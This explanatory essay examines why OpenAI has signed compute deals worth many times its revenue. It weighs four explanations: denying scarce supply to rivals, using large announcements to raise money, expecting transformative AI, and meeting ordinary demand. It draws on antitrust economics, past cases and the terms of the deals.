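# Why OpenAI Is Buying So Much Computing Power: Denying Rivals, Raising Money, or Expecting Transformative AI

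## What OpenAI has committed to and four explanations for it

Since January 2025, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has announced agreements to buy or rent computing power from chipmakers, cloud companies and data center developers. The industry refers to chips, data centers and electricity collectively as compute. A compute commitment can be anything from a nonbinding letter to a contract that requires payment, and OpenAI has made several kinds. Together, its commitments are worth dozens of times its 2025 revenue.

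Some observers see the spending as a sign that OpenAI's leaders expect transformative AI soon, meaning AI that changes the economy or the pace of research on the scale of the industrial revolution. OpenAI could also have reasons that don't depend on that expectation. It might want to keep scarce supplies from rivals or impress investors, or it might just need the capacity to serve its current customers.

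### What an AI data center needs

AI data centers train new models and run finished ones for users, which is called inference. Both jobs require processors, memory, electricity and buildings. All of these are hard to get in large quantities, though for different reasons.

The processors are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia is the leading supplier and AMD its main competitor. Other firms, including Broadcom, help customers build their own AI chips, usually called accelerators. Companies that design chips often do not make them. In the risk disclosures attached to its OpenAI deal, AMD (2025) said it relies on outside manufacturers to produce enough chips on time, and on other companies for memory. These designers therefore cannot raise output on their own. The deals of autumn 2025 give some idea of the lead times. Nvidia and AMD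 planned their first deployments for the second half of 2026, and Broadcom's deployments were planned to run to the end of 2029.

Each processor also needs fast memory close by to hold the model it is running. The standard type is DRAM, and AI processors use a stacked form of it, high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers cut both from silicon discs called wafers. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, together hold about 70% of the DRAM market and nearly 80% of the high-bandwidth memory market, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix set to supply chips to OpenAI's Stargate project* (2025). Increasing supply requires new factories, which take years to build and equip. When the two companies joined OpenAI's plans, TrendForce noted that SK Hynix was already adding factories. Introl's *Samsung and SK Hynix Join Stargate*, a vendor's blog post and so a source to use with some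 care, put the rise in server DRAM prices at 60–70%.

Builders measure a data center by the electricity it draws. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a nuclear reactor. OpenAI executives estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs around $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. Power is probably the slowest input to expand. In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to lease a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where it expects the first 0.8 GW in 2028, largely on existing grid infrastructure (OpenAI, 2026). The other nine tenths of the site must wait for new power plants and transmission lines, and construction runs to 2032. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, puts the cost at $33 billion for a power plant and $4.2 billion for the lines. Data Center Frontier's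 *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains that the developer is building power generation, lines and the data center at the same time because the regional grid is too congested to deliver several gigawatts soon.

The building itself can go up faster. Work was under way in Abilene, Texas, in January 2025, and Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips there that June, according to OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025). Getting permission to build is becoming the harder part. In November 2026, US voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure, and two days later OpenAI repeated a pledge to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its sites require, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (2026).

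These lead times make OpenAI's motives harder to infer. A company that wants a large data center in 2030 has to arrange the power for it years ahead, before it knows how many customers it will have. A buyer with almost any motive would likely place very large orders early.

### The main deals

The first commitment was Stargate, a new company that OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank introduced in *Announcing The Stargate Project* (OpenAI, 2025). The company "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in US data centers for OpenAI. Oracle, which rents out cloud computing, was a founding investor and soon became the largest supplier. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it had signed an agreement to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025).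 Less than two weeks later, OpenAI (2025) put the value of its partnership with Oracle above $300 billion.

Six more deals followed in six weeks. OpenAI (2025) and Nvidia planned at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the capacity came online. OpenAI (2025) then announced a monthly production target for Samsung and SK Hynix. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40 percent of global DRAM* estimates that the target may equal around 40% of world DRAM output. OpenAI (2025) next made a deal with AMD, and then one with Broadcom to help develop and deploy accelerators of OpenAI's own design. At the end of October, OpenAI (2025) disclosed a large new purchase from Microsoft, its long-standing backer. In the same agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's compute provider. Six days later, OpenAI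 (2025) announced its first big contract with Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026, Amazon extended the contract and agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it subject to conditions.

| Date | Partner | Size | Legal form at announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 21, 2025 | Stargate (SoftBank, Oracle, MGX) | $500 billion over four years | Stated intention, final agreements still to come |
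| July 22, 2025 | Oracle | 4.5 GW, later valued at over $300 billion across five years | Agreement to develop capacity; purchase agreement confirmed in September |
| September 22, 2025 | Nvidia | At least 10 GW | Letter of intent |
| October 1, 2025 | Samsung and SK Hynix | Target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month | Letters of intent |
| October 6, 2025 | AMD | 6 GW | Definitive agreement, with a warrant for AMD shares |
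| October 13, 2025 | Broadcom | 10 GW | Term sheet |
| October 28, 2025 | Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services | Purchase contract |
| November 3, 2025 | Amazon | $38 billion over seven years | Multi-year agreement |
| February 2026 | Amazon (extension) | $100 billion over eight years, including about 2 GW | Expansion of the existing agreement |
| August 17, 2026 | SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Ohio campus) | About 8 GW | 20-year lease, dependent on permits and financing |

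Adding up the rows would count some capacity twice. Oracle's 4.5 GW is part of Stargate's total. A chip deal and a data center deal may also cover the same capacity. For example, OpenAI can take AMD's chips either directly or through cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and AMD announce multibillion-dollar partnership*. Amazon's first contract gives OpenAI access to Nvidia GPUs, and the Ohio campus will house only Nvidia hardware.

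Estimates of the total therefore depend on what they include. In October 2025, The Decoder gave a figure of roughly $1 trillion for agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, which covered more than 20 GW at $50 billion a gigawatt. It counted Nvidia's letter of intent as a firm commitment. AIStockWire, a small tracking site, counted only signed contracts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) and arrived at $730.4 billion for OpenAI, including about $550 billion from the Oracle and Microsoft contracts. OpenAI's own spending target also rose, from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in a July presentation to investors, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

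OpenAI took in $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times figures relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The signed contracts alone come to about 56 times that year's revenue. Revenue jumped nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), but the company was still far from making a profit (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). By the end of November, sales were running at about $50 billion a year, a pace that had held for two months (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*).

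Comparing a multi-year total with one year's revenue exaggerates the gap, but the gap is still large on a yearly basis. TechSpot reported that the Oracle contract takes effect in 2027 and averages $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI now earns annually from all its customers. In October 2025 Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, said that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". OpenAI's revenue has roughly quadrupled since then, which weakens his objection but does not refute it.

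### How binding the commitments are

A letter of intent states what two parties plan to do, usually without obliging either to do it. OpenAI and Nvidia said in theirs that they still had to settle the details. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI's next funding round was $30 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The memory agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix were also letters of intent. A term sheet, such as the one with Broadcom, sets out the main terms of a deal and normally leaves the full contract for later.

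An option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something on set terms. AMD's warrant is an option that lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each, in stages that depend on how many chips OpenAI deploys and on AMD's share price. Options can also cover data center capacity. Nvidia has one on the last 3.75 GW of the Ohio site, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. An option on capacity can keep it from other buyers while the holder decides whether to buy, for much less than the capacity would cost.

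OpenAI's Ohio lease runs for 20 years, but OpenAI owes nothing until SB Energy finishes a part of the site and makes it available. After that, Nvidia bears much of the risk. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, Nvidia must cover the gap, up to $105 billion in total, between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers by finding another tenant or selling. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

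The strictest commitments require the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, has such minimum-spend contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, though it can leave any of the three if the supplier seriously breaches the terms. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable. Anthropic disclosed the terms because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has no such public filing, and most of its contract value comes with no published cancellation terms, so outsiders don't know how much of the $730.4 billion it would owe if it needed none of the computing.

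### Four explanations

*Preemption* means buying scarce supply early, at least partly to keep it from rivals. Quartz's *Tracking OpenAI's flurry of deals with Nvidia, Walmart, AMD, and more* summed up part of OpenAI's approach in 2025 as "lock down what's scarce". A buyer worried about shortages might do that only to meet its own needs, which would not be preemption.

A *fundraising narrative* is a public story about future scale that makes investors and suppliers more willing to provide money. On this account, OpenAI gets some of the benefit of a large announcement the day it makes it, even if no one builds the data center. Suppliers have reason to join in, since Oracle's market value rose by $244 billion after its deal and AMD's shares gained nearly 24% in a day.

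If the *expectation of transformative AI* explains the purchases, OpenAI is buying compute because it expects AI to do a large share of all work, including AI research. If AI did that much work, even a trillion dollars of compute might be too little. OpenAI itself has described the Nvidia systems as a step "on the path to deploying superintelligence".

*Ordinary demand* is the simplest explanation. Every user takes up computing time, and OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025. By February 2026, when it wrote that "AI demand is surging", it also had over 9 million paying business users. The other three explanations have to account for something that growth in OpenAI's current products does not.

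All four explanations can be true at once. In its Ohio announcement, OpenAI gave "frontier training and growing demand for our products" as its reasons and added that it expected the capacity to help "maintain our lead". The motives also reinforce each other. A company that expects transformative AI has more to gain from holding back its rivals, and investors will fund plans for future scale only if they partly believe in them. It is more useful to ask how much smaller the purchases would be without each motive than to ask which explanation is true. If OpenAI would have ordered nine gigawatts for its own use and ordered ten to leave less for others, preemption is a real motive but explains a tenth of the order.

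OpenAI's reasons for buying so much compute matter to people who forecast AI. Its leaders see unreleased models and internal research, so their spending might be evidence of what they expect, perhaps more reliable evidence than their public statements. But if much of the spending is meant to block rivals and attract investors, it is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Spending that only keeps up with ChatGPT's growth is weak evidence too, because a fast-growing product needs more compute even if its models stop improving.

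## The case that OpenAI buys scarce supply to keep it from rivals

The supply of chips, memory and power grows slowly, so for several years any capacity that one company reserves may be unavailable to others. An AI company that runs short of compute has to limit how much its customers can use, and it has less left over to train its next model. OpenAI therefore gains from a rival's shortage as well as from its own supply. Since OpenAI would have wanted most of this capacity anyway, the extra cost of buying somewhat more than it needed, or somewhat earlier, could be small compared with the value of staying ahead.

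### How a company gains by raising its rivals' costs

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors quit and then raises its prices. Predatory pricing guarantees losses now for uncertain profits later, and a large company loses money faster than its small victim. A company that makes its rivals' inputs more expensive can profit right away, because rivals with higher costs sell less. It can then raise its own prices or take their customers, even if every rival stays in business.

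Their model has one dominant company and many small rivals. When an input becomes scarcer, the rivals' marginal cost goes up, meaning the cost of making one more unit. They sell less and the market price rises. The dominant company comes out ahead if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If it keeps its output constant, the price rise works out as:

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + d ÷ (s × r)]

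Here *s* is the rivals' share of the market, *d* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and *r* is the percentage by which rivals expand output for the same price rise. Suppose the rivals have half the market, *d* and *r* are both 1, and the rivals' marginal cost rises by $10. The price then rises by $3.33, and the strategy is profitable if it raises the dominant company's cost per unit by less than that. If customers can easily do without the product, *d* is high and the dominant company gains less.

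Some ways of raising rivals' costs are almost free, such as getting regulators to adopt a product standard that only the rivals find hard to meet. Buying up an input is expensive because it raises the price for the buyer too. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, showed that it can still be profitable, and gave an example in which the buyer has no use for the input. In their terms, a company overbuys when the last unit costs it more than the revenue it earns from using that unit. The cost includes the higher price it now pays for the other units it buys. The excess of cost over revenue is what the company spends on holding back its rivals. Economists could measure this in principle, but Salop and Scheffman found no simple benchmark for telling a strategic purchase from an ordinary one when the buyer uses everything it buys.

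Krattenmaker and Salop's *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986) gives several reasons why a buyer that drives up the price of an input might suffer less than its rivals. The buyer might need less of the input for each unit it sells, make some of the input itself, or have a long-term contract that protects its price. The last reason could apply to OpenAI. If its multi-year contracts fix prices, companies that buy later will bear most of any increase.

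Older antitrust cases mistakenly treated any large purchase as shutting out other buyers. When OpenAI signs for a gigawatt and uses it, it removes a gigawatt of supply from the market, but also its own demand for a gigawatt, so the price for the remaining buyers need not change. Their costs go up if OpenAI takes more than it would otherwise have used. They can also go up if it takes most of the cheapest supply, which for data centers probably means sites that already have a grid connection.

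When it is signed, a contract meant to secure supply looks the same as one meant to keep supply from rivals. The difference is how much the buyer expects to use, and even the buyer may be unsure of that. A company that orders 10 GW for 2030 when its own forecasts range from 6 to 14 GW could be guarding against a shortage, keeping supply from rivals, or both.

### Capacity as a deterrent

A company can also discourage rivals by building capacity of its own, without making their inputs scarcer. The economist Michael Spence proposed in 1977 that established companies keep idle capacity as a threat to newcomers. But the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explain that Spence's result relied on a threat the company might have no reason to carry out. Once a newcomer has arrived, flooding the market may hurt the established company more than sharing it would.

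*The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit 1980, from a 1979 working paper) offered a better account. Once a company has spent money on capacity that it cannot get back, producing more costs it relatively little, so it will produce more if a rival appears. A rival that foresees this may stay away. In this account, the established company uses its capacity. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues 2000) found conditions under which the company might leave some capacity idle, and traced the deterrent effect to the time that companies need to build capacity.

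Anthropic and Google are already in the market, so for them the question is how much to build. The logic of deterring rivals through investment still applies fairly well. Most of the cost of an AI data center comes before the first customer uses it, and a rival that expects plentiful, cheap computing in 2028 has less reason to borrow for its own. But the investment has to be hard to reverse, and the rival has to see it before deciding, as it does in the standard version of the model that Ellison's *Strategic Investment* sets out for students. OpenAI's letters of intent with Nvidia and the memory makers were public but easy to abandon.

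### Alcoa and Weyerhaeuser

Smelting aluminum takes a lot of electricity, and in the 1890s the cheapest source was usually water power. Judge Learned Hand (1945), in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, recounted that the company now known as Alcoa began signing contracts with power companies in 1895 or earlier. At least three of these contracts barred the power company from supplying other aluminum makers. The US government sued in May 1912, and a decree the following month declared several of Alcoa's restrictive agreements unlawful. The decree, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, also quotes a 1905 agreement that restricted what a chemical company could do with its bauxite, the ore used to make aluminum. Alcoa did not tell the government about some of its power contracts at the time, and the trial judge believed its later explanation that it had forgotten them.

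According to Krattenmaker and Salop, Alcoa seems to have taken no electricity from some of the power companies it had contracts with. A buyer gets nothing from such a contract except its rivals' exclusion, so there is little doubt about the motive. OpenAI has announced no deal in which a supplier promises not to supply other AI companies.

Another charge in the 1945 case is closer to OpenAI's situation. Alcoa had repeatedly expanded before demand for aluminum grew, and it had accumulated bauxite that newcomers would need. Hand held that the early expansion had helped Alcoa keep its monopoly illegally. He apparently did not accept that Alcoa had overbought its inputs, because the trial judge had already found that Alcoa did not mean to deprive rivals of those inputs. Krattenmaker and Salop knew of no court that had condemned a company simply for buying goods it then used.

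The most relevant modern case is *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co., Inc.* (2007), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered a complaint by Ross-Simmons, a Washington State sawmill that had closed in 2001. Weyerhaeuser, a much larger competitor, was buying about 65% of the region's red alder logs. Logs make up as much as 75% of a mill's costs, and between 1998 and 2001 their price rose while the price of finished lumber fell. Ross-Simmons argued that Weyerhaeuser had deliberately overpaid for logs. The trial judge told the jury to decide whether Weyerhaeuser had bought more logs than it needed, or paid more than necessary, in order to keep them from Ross-Simmons. The jury found that it had, and the damages came to about $79 million after being tripled.

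The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that judgment. It ruled that a plaintiff must prove that the high bids pushed the buyer's costs above its revenue from the finished goods, and that the buyer had a dangerous probability of recovering the loss by forcing input prices down. The justices were worried about punishing ordinary competition, and they listed innocent reasons to bid high, including misjudging one's needs, rising demand, and buying extra as a hedge against future shortages. OpenAI could give any of these reasons for its purchases.

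The ruling covers what a plaintiff must prove in court, and an observer needs less evidence than that to suspect a motive. Comparing OpenAI's costs with its revenue would also reveal little about its motives, because its costs already far exceed its revenue, and a young company can lose that much money for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Weyerhaeuser's alleged plan also differs from the one that critics attribute to OpenAI. A sawmill that eliminates other buyers can then buy logs cheaply, whereas OpenAI would have to recover its costs from its own customers, through a larger market share or higher prices.

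### What it would cost to deny a gigawatt

The strategy is worthwhile only if three conditions hold. New supply must come slowly, or producers will soon replace what the buyer took. Rivals must lack good substitutes. And the buyer must be able to afford what it doesn't use. This last condition is hard to meet with processors, because newer ones soon outperform them. Land with a grid connection probably keeps its value better.

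An example with invented figures shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $12 billion a year, and OpenAI buys one more gigawatt than it can use. It rents the spare gigawatt to companies that don't compete with it for $9 billion a year, losing $3 billion. Its rivals find substitutes for 70% of that gigawatt and go without the remaining 0.3 GW. Denying them that 0.3 GW has cost OpenAI $3 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt denied. In general, the cost per gigawatt denied is the buyer's loss on each spare gigawatt divided by the share that rivals cannot replace.

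| Illustrative case | OpenAI's loss per GW taken | Share rivals replace | Cost per GW denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $3 billion | 70% | $10 billion |
| Rivals have few substitutes | $3 billion | 20% | $3.75 billion |
| Rivals have many substitutes | $3 billion | 90% | $30 billion |
| Spare capacity rents for only $6 billion | $6 billion | 70% | $20 billion |
| OpenAI pays $0.5 billion for an option and never buys | $0.5 billion | 70% | $1.7 billion |

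The last row, where OpenAI pays only for an option, is the most favorable to the preemption theory. OpenAI also loses nothing on capacity it ends up using. A nonbinding letter would cost even less, but it would leave the supplier free to sell to someone else.

Anthropic's sales give a rough idea of what denying a rival one gigawatt might be worth to OpenAI. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $30 billion in April 2026. OpenAI estimated that month that Anthropic had 1.4 GW in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026. That works out to roughly $8 billion to $21 billion of yearly sales per gigawatt. OpenAI would win only some of the customers Anthropic turned away, and it would need compute to serve them. On those figures, paying $10 billion a year to deny a rival one gigawatt looks like a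 poor investment.

Buying compute to keep it from rivals would make more sense if a lead in compute compounds, with more compute leading to better models, more revenue, and then still more compute. Denying a rival a gigawatt in 2027 could then give OpenAI years of advantage. People who expect transformative AI soon have the most reason to believe this, so the strongest version of the preemption theory relies partly on the expectation of transformative AI, the explanation it is supposed to replace.

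### Whom OpenAI might want to hold back

Buying up Nvidia's processors would not stop Anthropic, the rival that OpenAI compares itself with most. Anthropic runs its models on a mix of Google's and Amazon's chips and has considered designing its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*, which puts the cost of designing an advanced chip at around half a billion dollars. Every AI data center needs memory and electricity, however, whichever processors it uses, so a buyer that wanted to hold back all its rivals at once would do best to buy those. The preemption theory therefore fits the agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory, better than it fits OpenAI's other deals.

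Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be hard to shut out of the market for computing power. Krattenmaker and Salop argued that rivals often cannot prevent their exclusion by outbidding the buyer. In one of their examples, exclusion is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the rivals 50, so the buyer wins the auction even though consumers lose another 75. The buyer is bidding for market power, while the rivals are bidding only for the smaller profits of a competitive market. But Krattenmaker and Salop made an exception for an input that a company cannot operate without, such as an airport gate for an airline. A company would pay up to the value of all its future profits for such an input. Compute is close to being one for an AI developer, and the large technology companies have much more cash than OpenAI. Krattenmaker and Salop also expected exclusion to succeed more often when the excluding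 company is large and its targets are small.

OpenAI might also buy memory to hold back AI that people run on their own phones and computers, which could replace some paid use of ChatGPT. Those devices need ordinary memory, which is made from the same kind of wafers as data center memory, so a shortage would make them more expensive or less capable. Millions of phone buyers cannot coordinate to outbid OpenAI. But this seems a weak reason to buy memory by itself, because OpenAI alone would pay, while every company selling AI from data centers would benefit, including Google and Anthropic.

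OpenAI may also want more power over its suppliers. With orders at AMD and Broadcom, it depends less on Nvidia and can ask for better terms. But this works against keeping supply from rivals, because orders that make AMD and Broadcom stronger alternatives to Nvidia also help other companies that want one. Broadcom, for example, agreed on a project with OpenAI in October 2025, and six months later it was part of a deal with Google to provide Anthropic with about 3.5 GW of computing capacity from 2027, according to Quartz.

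### Why OpenAI would announce its purchases

A serious objection to the idea that OpenAI was trying to deny supply to others is that it published the sizes, partners and start dates of its largest deals, often with a press release from each side. A company trying to corner an input would normally buy quietly, because each announcement gives rivals a reason to place their own orders and shows suppliers that they can charge more, including to OpenAI the next time it buys.

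The best reply, drawn from Dixit's argument, is that capacity deters only the rivals who know about it, so a company that wanted Anthropic or its lenders to hesitate over a large data center would want publicity. An announcement may also come too late to help rivals, who can only join the queue if a supplier has already committed its output for the next two years. OpenAI announced its letters with both Korean memory makers on the same day, so neither had much chance to raise its price after learning of the other's letter.

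The reply works for OpenAI's signed purchases from Oracle and Microsoft, which would be costly to escape, but not well for the letters of intent. Rivals can read the terms and see that OpenAI is free to walk away, and a supplier with a better offer can walk away too. If OpenAI had a strategic reason for publicizing the letters, it was more likely to impress investors than to frighten Google.

### What OpenAI has written about its lead

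The best documentary evidence is a note OpenAI sent to some of its investors in April 2026 with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent it after Anthropic had announced a more powerful model called Mythos. Kim, who gives the fullest account, reports that OpenAI put its own capacity at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, which would be about a third more than its estimate for Anthropic that year. OpenAI expected Anthropic to reach 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. It had identified more than 8 GW for itself and was planning for 30 GW by 2030. It said its own growth was "materially ahead and widening", even if Anthropic reached 8 GW.

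OpenAI also explained why the gap was useful. It called compute "a product constraint", meaning that a company without enough cannot serve its customers or improve its products. According to Quartz, it referred investors to an analyst's suggestion that Anthropic had limited Mythos to a few partners because it was short of capacity. The official reason was safety. In a memo to staff, OpenAI's revenue chief similarly called Anthropic's smaller purchases a "strategic misstep".

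These documents show that OpenAI's leaders watch their rival's capacity closely and value being ahead of it. A company that cared only about its own customers would have little reason to estimate how many gigawatts a competitor will have in two years. The preemption theory depends on OpenAI having this interest in its relative position.

The two documents don't show that OpenAI bought anything in order to deny it to Anthropic. Both attribute Anthropic's shortage to its own caution, which OpenAI told investors now looked like "underestimating how fast demand would arrive". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended spending less. In December 2025 he said that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and in February he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of the others. OpenAI also expected Anthropic's capacity to grow at least fivefold in two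 years, which would be a strange forecast if OpenAI had been trying to cut Anthropic off.

OpenAI was explaining to investors why the expensive expansion they had financed had been worth the money. Both companies were considering going public at the time. The note also came after the deals, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended when they signed them in 2025. Kim, who thinks OpenAI was right, presents the purchases as a bet on demand that paid off, which is the ordinary explanation.

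No public email, court exhibit or interview shows an OpenAI executive saying the company made a purchase to keep supply from rivals. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because companies rarely write such things down, particularly after antitrust cases like Alcoa's. The most useful document would be OpenAI's internal forecast of its own needs when it signed each deal. If its orders went well beyond even the optimistic end of that forecast, the theory would become much more plausible.

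## The case that large announcements serve to raise money

OpenAI cannot pay for its computing out of sales, so it depends on outside financing. In 2025 it told investors that it might not make a profit until 2029 and could use up $115 billion by then, according to Futuriom's *AMD Expands Market With OpenAI Deal* (2025). OpenAI had raised about $47 billion by that October, according to The Decoder. Investors, lenders and suppliers will provide the rest only if they believe OpenAI will become much larger, and a deal with a well-known chipmaker may persuade them better than a forecast would.

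Richard Waters made this case in his Financial Times column *OpenAI is upping the ante massively*, published the week of the Nvidia announcement. He thought the deals looked like "a calculated display of self-confidence" for customers, employees and partners while OpenAI's technical lead was shrinking and the company was going through a messy restructuring. He also saw them as the start of a campaign to raise money from financial markets. He put the plans at roughly $1 trillion of capital spending and thought it "far from clear how much of this capacity will ever be built".

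Gil Luria, the DA Davidson analyst who doubted that OpenAI could afford its commitments, is quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Computing Deals Pass Trillion Dollar Mark* linking the deals to Silicon Valley's "fake it until you make it" ethos, which includes getting other people to put something at risk. He said many big companies now had "a lot of skin in the game on OpenAI". If he is right, each announcement gives another powerful company a reason to keep OpenAI solvent.

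### How an announcement could bring in money

When OpenAI announces a large order, the supplier's shares rise because investors expect it to sell more. The supplier can then raise money more cheaply and use some of it to support OpenAI, by buying its shares or guaranteeing its debts. The new money supports a higher valuation for OpenAI. With both, OpenAI can sign a larger deal that the next supplier's investors will take seriously.

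Suppliers in many industries lend to, invest in or guarantee the debts of their own customers, a practice called vendor financing. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, reports that startups that build data centers have sometimes paid 15% interest, while a company like Microsoft might pay 6% to 9%. Besides providing cash, Nvidia's investment could let OpenAI borrow at rates closer to Microsoft's. One analyst compared this to asking your parents to co-sign a mortgage. On $10 billion of debt, a drop from 15% to 8% saves $700 million a year.

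Nvidia benefits through its sales. New Street Research, a Wall Street firm, estimated that every $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI would bring it $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. If Nvidia keeps more than 29 cents of each dollar of those sales as profit, it makes money overall even if its OpenAI shares become worthless. But this assumes that OpenAI can get the other $25 billion elsewhere, and that it would not have bought the chips without the investment.

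During the dot-com boom, telecom equipment makers such as Cisco, Nortel and Lucent lent money to their customers, a practice known as vendor financing. Just before the crash, according to Kahn, the five largest had provided financing worth more than 123% of their combined earnings. When the customers failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the sales. Kahn thought in September 2025 that such financing still accounted for a fairly small share of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia has since gone further, for example by guaranteeing part of the value of OpenAI's Ohio campus.

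### AMD's one-cent shares

The AMD deal is the best example to study because AMD had to publish many of the terms. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to US regulators, describes a warrant that gives OpenAI until October 2030 to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, which would cost $1.6 million in total.

OpenAI earns the shares in blocks. It gets the first block after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and it gets all the shares only if it buys six gigawatts, either directly or through other companies. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600 for the last block, and further technical and commercial conditions apply. AMD blacked out the schedule, so outsiders don't know how large each block is. OpenAI's binding commitment covers only the first gigawatt.

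AMD's shares closed at $164.67 on the last trading day before the announcement, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake*. The table shows what all 160 million shares would be worth at that price and at three others.

| AMD share price | Occasion | Value of 160 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| $164.67 | Last close before the announcement | $26 billion |
| About $204 | After the one-day rise of nearly 24% | $33 billion |
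| About $484 | November 3, 2026 | $77 billion |
| $600 | Target for the last block | $96 billion |

Before the deal, AMD was worth about $267 billion, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The one-day rise in its share price therefore added roughly $63 billion, more than twice what the shares promised to OpenAI had been worth the day before. AMD could offer OpenAI about a tenth of the company and still leave its existing shareholders richer, as long as investors believed OpenAI would follow through on its orders.

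The warrant also becomes more valuable when AMD's share price rises, whereas an ordinary discount would save OpenAI a fixed amount on each chip. OpenAI therefore profits from news that pleases AMD's investors. Once it has the shares, it can sell them and spend the cash on more chips.

But the warrant may be little more than an unusual discount. AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat it as one for tax purposes, and AMD described it as a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign. At $600 a share, it would be worth $16 billion per gigawatt. Waters reported that analysts expected Nvidia to sell $350–400 billion of chips under its own deal with OpenAI, or $35–40 billion per gigawatt. If AMD's chips cost about the same, the warrant could amount to a discount of at least 40%. A chipmaker far behind the market leader might well offer that much to win a major customer.

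AMD's deal with Meta supports this reading. In February 2026, AMD gave Meta a warrant for the same number of shares at the same price, also tied to purchases of up to six gigawatts, according to its quarterly report (AMD, 2026). Meta's profits are large enough that it does not need AMD's shares to pay for data centers. Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research thought the incentives had helped with some sales but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more (Colliander, 2026).

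By September 26, 2026, almost a year after the announcement, OpenAI had not earned any shares or money from the warrant. AMD's share price passed $600 in autumn 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*, but OpenAI also has to buy the chips to earn the shares. AMD was only starting to ship the MI450 that autumn, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026).

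### What happened to the suppliers' shares

Oracle's shares rose about 36% in one day in September 2025, after it reported $455 billion in contracted future revenue. Most of that revenue came from its OpenAI contract. Fortune (2025) noted that some analysts were already warning about Oracle's reliance on one unproven customer. Broadcom's shares rose almost 10% on the day of its announcement. Nvidia's rose about 4%, and Waters wrote that the gains "quickly dissipated" within the week.

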